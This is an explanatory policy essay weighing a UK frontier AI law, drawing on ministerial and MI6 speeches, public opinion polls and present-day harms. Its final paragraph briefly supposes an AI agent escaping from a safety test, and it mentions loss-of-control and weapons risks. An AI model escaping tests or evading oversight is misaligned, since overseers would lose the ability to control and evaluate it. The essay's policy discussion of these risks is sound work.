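Others expect a law to help growth by making AI more trustworthy. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said that Britain would not become an AI superpower unless the government built broad public trust, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. In the institute's polling, more than half of people with no direct experience of AI regarded it as a risk, compared with a quarter of regular users.

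This gap does not prove that distrust keeps people from using AI. Experience may make users less afraid, or cautious people may avoid AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* also found that people with good experiences of AI were still concerned about its effects on society.

Parker cites more specific evidence from professionals. In a study of general practice by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a large majority of doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She adds that many police forces have held back from newer biometric technology because they lacked clear rules. These are good reasons to write rules for how doctors and police use these technologies, but weaker reasons to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which a doctor choosing transcription software may not have in mind.

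Neither side has much evidence on growth, but what there is supports a narrow law over a broad one more clearly than it supports having no law.

### Who decides how much risk the public bears

Each developer now decides how dangerous a model can be before the company holds it back. The accountability argument for legislating is that elected governments should make this decision. Burnham made this argument on 30 November, saying that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to the Prime Minister's Office.

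Statements from inside the companies make the argument more urgent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI reliably do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. Lin reports that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. His figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check, but Anthropic itself warned prospective investors in October that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Prospective investors can decide not to buy the shares, but the rest of the public has no similar way to avoid the risk.

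One good reply is that ministers know far less about the models than the people who build them, and could make worse decisions. A law could reduce this problem by requiring ministers to take advice from AISI. Another good reply is that ministers have their own incentives to take risks, such as the hope of investment before an election. A law could reduce this problem by making them publish their reasons when they let a dangerous model go on sale.

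A harder reply to answer is that an elected government has already decided against a testing law. Jonathan Reynolds, the minister who rejected it, answers to Parliament, and voters can punish his party for the decision. But they elected that party on a promise of binding regulation, and his decision leaves each later judgement about a model to the company that made it.

### What Burnham and the head of MI6 asked for

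Burnham asked other governments to agree on his four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and more benefit with less risk. Transparency includes reporting incidents quickly, and reducing risk includes keeping AI away from people who would misuse it.

He asked companies only for transparency and cooperation with AISI. The only legislation he promised was the cyber bill, with an amendment committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the committee session what governments should do. The office did not publish their answers.

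Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, spoke at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December. She was more specific about what companies should do. As Lin reports, she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" for three things:

- independent tests of the most advanced models before release;
- priority for defenders when a model has serious offensive capabilities;
- a human at the decision point as AI systems become more autonomous.

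Metreweli wanted Britain and China to agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and testing and evaluation. Much of *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026) is about wars and distrust between states, and its warning of "unprecedented danger" follows a passage on how easily governments can misread hostile acts that fall short of war. A hotline would help with that problem, and no domestic law could replace it.

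*MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that MI6 is tracking whether AI could speed up access to chemical or biological weapons, or help attackers break the cryptography that protects the economy.

Metreweli's best argument for testing before release was that nobody can recall a released model, which she called "a one-way door". This is literally true only of open-weight models. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, so a dangerous flaw in one of them could be on many computers before anyone found it.

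Neither Burnham nor Metreweli asked Parliament for a frontier AI law. Constantin describes Metreweli as wanting testing before release to become the norm, which companies could establish voluntarily. But ministers could not enforce a norm if companies refused to follow it. Both speakers also wanted developers to favour trustworthy users, and it is hard to see how a company could do that while publishing the weights of a model with strong offensive abilities.

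### What British polls show

Large majorities in British polls support regulating AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents. The research organisation NatCen carried out the survey in November 2024, according to its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. In late 2025, the institute polled another 1,928 adults about regulation alone.

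Other organisations have also commissioned polls. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a survey run with YouGov. *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. ITIF, the American think tank that runs the Center for Data Innovation, published *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), which gives the same result as the research company Public First on a choice between speed and responsibility.

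| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, November 2024 | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% said yes, up from 62% in the previous survey |
| Parker, late 2025 | Companies should hold back AI products "until they are proved to be safe", at the cost of delay | 89% agreed |
| Parker, late 2025 | Should safety testing be mandatory? | 82% supported it |
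| Parker, late 2025 | Does it matter that Britain keeps pace with other countries, "even if this means lighter rules"? | 38% agreed |
| ControlAI, 2025 | Should the AI Security Institute become a regulator? Should there be a licensing regime? | 74% and 71% in support |
| Figueiredo, March 2026 | Should the government require tests for AI-related harms before release? | Four in five said yes |
| ITIF, 2024 | Should policymakers be cautious about new laws, to avoid unintended consequences? | 56% said yes |
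| Public First, 2024 | Should Britain put the technological frontier first, or responsible development even if countries like China take the lead? | 39% chose the frontier, 43% responsible development |

Except where the table uses quotation marks, it paraphrases the questions.

Poll answers depend heavily on what people are told they would give up. In one poll, 89% would accept slower progress in exchange for proof of safety. When Public First named China as the possible winner, the public was almost evenly split. Opinion may also have changed between the polls, but the 89% does not show support for a law regardless of what people would have to give up. Those respondents were also asked about proof of safety, which current tests cannot provide for frontier models.

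A poll's sponsor can also matter. In February 2026 Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported a poll for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, under the headline that British voters backed "AI-friendly copyright reform". Responses to the government's own copyright consultation had pointed the other way, but neither is a neutral measure of opinion, because the consultation attracted people with a stake in the subject and the trade group had a stake in its poll.

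NatCen's British Social Attitudes research found broadly similar support for regulation across the political spectrum. But people on the left cared more about fairness and accuracy, while people on the right were more likely to see benefits in AI's speed and accuracy. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, which drew on a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, describes one group of voters with particularly strong views on children's safety and national sovereignty. Someone who wants "regulation" may therefore be thinking of deepfakes, job losses or foreign ownership, and have no opinion about pre-release testing.

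About three in five Britons said they were not fans of the AI giants, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). Parker found that 84% worried about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

These results weaken any claim that the public wants ministers to leave AI companies alone. They do not settle which models a law should cover, who should enforce it, or whether people would still support it if it delayed a new model's release in Britain by a month. They also do not show how many people would change their vote over the issue, which may explain why ministers have found it easy to go against public opinion.

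### Harms that AI already causes

Some critics think frontier safety is the wrong priority. Just before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group organised an open letter to Rishi Sunak from more than 100 organisations and individuals. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity because it concentrated on remote dangers. They cited algorithms that had already helped employers dismiss people and had unfairly profiled people for loans.

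Their argument became stronger in one respect in 2025, when AISI's remit stopped including bias, one of the harms the letter described. Breese writes that British legislators are caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, such as harm to mental health.

National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would 'boost comfort' with AI* reports that two thirds of respondents had encountered false information, financial fraud, deepfakes or another AI-related harm at least a few times. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people surveyed by Opinium in April 2026 were worried about AI's economic impact, and six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created. A law requiring safety tests on frontier models would do almost nothing about jobs.

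Frontier AI has not displaced all legislation on present harms, however. In his October speech Narayan listed a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a planned social media ban for under-16s. Ministers have acted on these subjects, though the frontier bill never appeared. But neither measure helps someone unfairly refused a loan by an automated system, and the data Act of 2025 relaxed some limits on automated decisions.

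The critics are right that a frontier law would not replace better protection at work or in lending. This does not show that Parliament should not pass such a law, because a model that helps someone make a weapon could also harm workers and borrowers. Requiring developers to disclose known faults and report serious incidents would help with both kinds of harm. A lender could learn that a model treated some applicants unfairly, and AISI could learn that an agent had escaped from a test. A bill limited to weapons and loss of control would help AISI but not the lender.
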